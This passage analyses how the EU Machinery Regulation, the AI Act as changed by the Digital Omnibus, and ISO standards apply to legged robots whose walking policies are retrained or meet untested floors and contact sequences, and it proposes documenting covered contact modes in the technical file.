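The AI Act is a separate EU law with extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Robot makers would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few of its articles apply directly. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023 1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* explains that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate AI Act assessment.

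The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Unless the Commission introduces them early, the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without them.

The Omnibus also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A walking policy seems to meet the second condition when the robot is heavy enough to injure someone if it falls. But the AI Act treats a product's safety component as high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment. Whether a robot needs one depends on the unsettled meaning of self-evolving behaviour, so a robot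 with a fixed policy may fall outside the new AI requirements too.

### Standards for contact and balance

The Regulation mostly sets goals, and manufacturers look to technical standards for detailed methods and limits. If a robot follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, so following an international standard does not by itself give a robot this presumption.

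The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers robot applications and the cells where robots work. The new edition includes guidance from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, on how hard a robot may press against or strike a person. That guidance distinguishes clamping from a brief blow and sets limits that vary by body part. It doesn't address whether a robot's foot grips the floor. ISO charges for the full text.

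ISO 25785-1, still in development in 2025, is intended for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. These robots have difficulty meeting the Machinery Regulation's requirements that a power failure not create a hazardous situation and that a machine be stable enough not to fall. A fixed arm can lock its brakes when it loses power, but a humanoid in mid-stride falls. If current technology cannot meet an objective, the Regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible. For a humanoid, this could mean keeping people out of the area where it might fall.

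### A retrained walking controller

Suppose the manufacturer of an inspection quadruped plans to retrain its walking policy every year. Each planned update falls outside the definition of a substantial modification, but the original risk assessment has to cover it. The manufacturer can't examine future networks in advance, but it could set limits, such as a maximum landing speed, and check each new network against them. The Regulation leaves the choice of limits to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must also account for design changes so that newly built robots stay in compliance.

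If a customer retrains the policy and the manufacturer did not plan for it, a new conformity assessment is required when the change meets the definition of a substantial modification. The customer can only determine whether it does by assessing the new risks, even if no new conformity assessment turns out to be needed.

The decision is harder when results are mixed. The combined controller that He and colleagues tested failed less often overall than the original, but failed in some runs where the original had succeeded. The definition refers to "increasing an existing risk" but leaves unclear whether better performance on one kind of terrain can offset worse performance on another.

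### The same controller on a slippery floor

Now suppose nobody changes the robot. Its gait pushes sideways against the floor with up to 40% of the downward force, and the manufacturer tested it on floors with friction coefficients from 0.5 to 0.9. The customer takes it onto wet tiles with a coefficient of 0.3, where its feet slip.

This is not a substantial modification, because the machine and its software have not changed. The Regulation requires self-propelled machines to slow down and stop safely under all the "ground and gradient conditions allowed for", but it sets no friction value for floors. The manufacturer decides which conditions to allow, and the instructions must state the conditions in which the robot remains stable.

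If the instructions permit wet tiles, the robot may not comply with the Machinery Regulation, and the manufacturer has to correct the problem. If they exclude wet tiles, the customer is using the robot outside its intended conditions. The manufacturer may still be responsible, because a risk assessment has to include misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, and people will predictably send an inspection robot across a wet floor. The Regulation does not require a new assessment just because the floor has changed, but member states can set their own rules to protect workers who use machines.

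### A contact sequence nobody listed

Suppose the quadruped's shank catches the edge of a stair, a standing foot slips, and the robot falls. The original risk assessment didn't include this sequence. Nobody has modified the machine, and the Regulation has no rule about new contact sequences.

It does require the manufacturer to identify hazards, though, and the robot falling on stairs is an obvious one. If a barrier keeps people off the stairs whenever the robot uses them, it protects them from a falling robot whichever contact came first. The existing assessment could then remain adequate even though its author never thought of this sequence of contacts.

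If people can be on the stairs, the fall may show that the robot doesn't comply. A manufacturer with reason to believe this must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robot, and must inform the authorities if it presents a risk. In practice, the manufacturer has to look at the hazard again. But the duty depends on evidence that the robot doesn't comply, and a new sequence alone may not be enough. National authorities can also require action on a robot that complies but still presents a risk.

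The manufacturer first has to hear about the fall. Where the risks justify it, manufacturers must test samples of products already on the market and, if necessary, keep a register of complaints. The Regulation places no general duty on customers to report unusual contacts. The AI requirements due by 2028 could help manufacturers learn of such events through monitoring after sale, but only for robots with high-risk AI.

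### Which changes trigger what

| Change | Substantial modification | New technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary footfall | No | No, if the certificate covers it |
| A customer adds an unplanned remote start that needs a new protective device connected to the safety controls | Yes | Not for the robot's motion |
| A customer retrains the walking policy without the manufacturer having planned for it | Only if it raises a risk and requires new protection of the specified kinds | Yes, unless the proof covers any controller |
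| The robot walks on a floor outside the tested friction range | No | Yes |
| An unlisted contact occurs | No | Yes |

The two kinds of trigger overlap only partly. With the remote start, for example, the robot walks exactly as before, but it could now start while someone is working on it.

### The case for assessing the product

A trotting quadruped that changes contact eight times a second goes through roughly 230,000 changes in an eight-hour shift. Nobody could formally assess the robot at each one, and most wouldn't require it. But a software update or a new protective device has a date and a person responsible for it. An inspector can compare the installed software with the approved version much more easily than work out whether a foot slipped days earlier. The European Union supports such checks by requiring machines to identify the software they need to operate safely and to collect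 evidence of changes to it.

Product rules also cover dangers that don't appear in the equations of motion, such as electric shocks, trapped fingers and software tampering. They don't depend on a mathematical model, which matters because verification tools still can't handle most walking policies.

A change in the floor can invalidate the safety evidence for a robot even if nobody has modified the robot. A rule that requires reassessment only after a modification does not cover this case.

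### The case for writing down the modes

The manufacturer's technical file could close part of this gap without any change in the law. It already has to contain test results and design calculations. For autonomous machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, it must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how the manufacturer validated it. An entry for the quadruped might read:

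- Contacts covered: feet only, landing singly or in diagonal pairs.
- Friction coefficient: 0.5 to 0.9.
- Landing speed: up to 1.2 metres per second.
- Delay in detecting contact: up to 20 milliseconds.
- Not covered: shank contact and sustained slipping.

With this list, the wet tiles and a retrained policy that lands at 1.4 metres per second are both outside the evidence. These gaps would not settle whether a modification is substantial, but they would show which risks need to be reassessed.

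Listing every possible change between contact modes would be impractical, because a quadruped's 81 modes allow up to 6,480 of them. The manufacturer could list only the changes it has evidence for and treat the rest as untested. Some manufacturers might resist even this, because a precise list would make it easier to show after an accident that the robot had made a change the manufacturer had no evidence for.

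Customers would also need to see some of the list. Manufacturers must keep the technical file for at least ten years and show it to authorities on request, but they don't have to give it to customers. Limits that a customer can check, such as floor friction, therefore belong in the instructions as well. An unlisted contact is harder to act on because somebody has to notice it first, through a monitor on the robot or in its logs. The Regulation's one-year record of safety decisions may not help, since it might not be required for a robot with a fixed walking policy.
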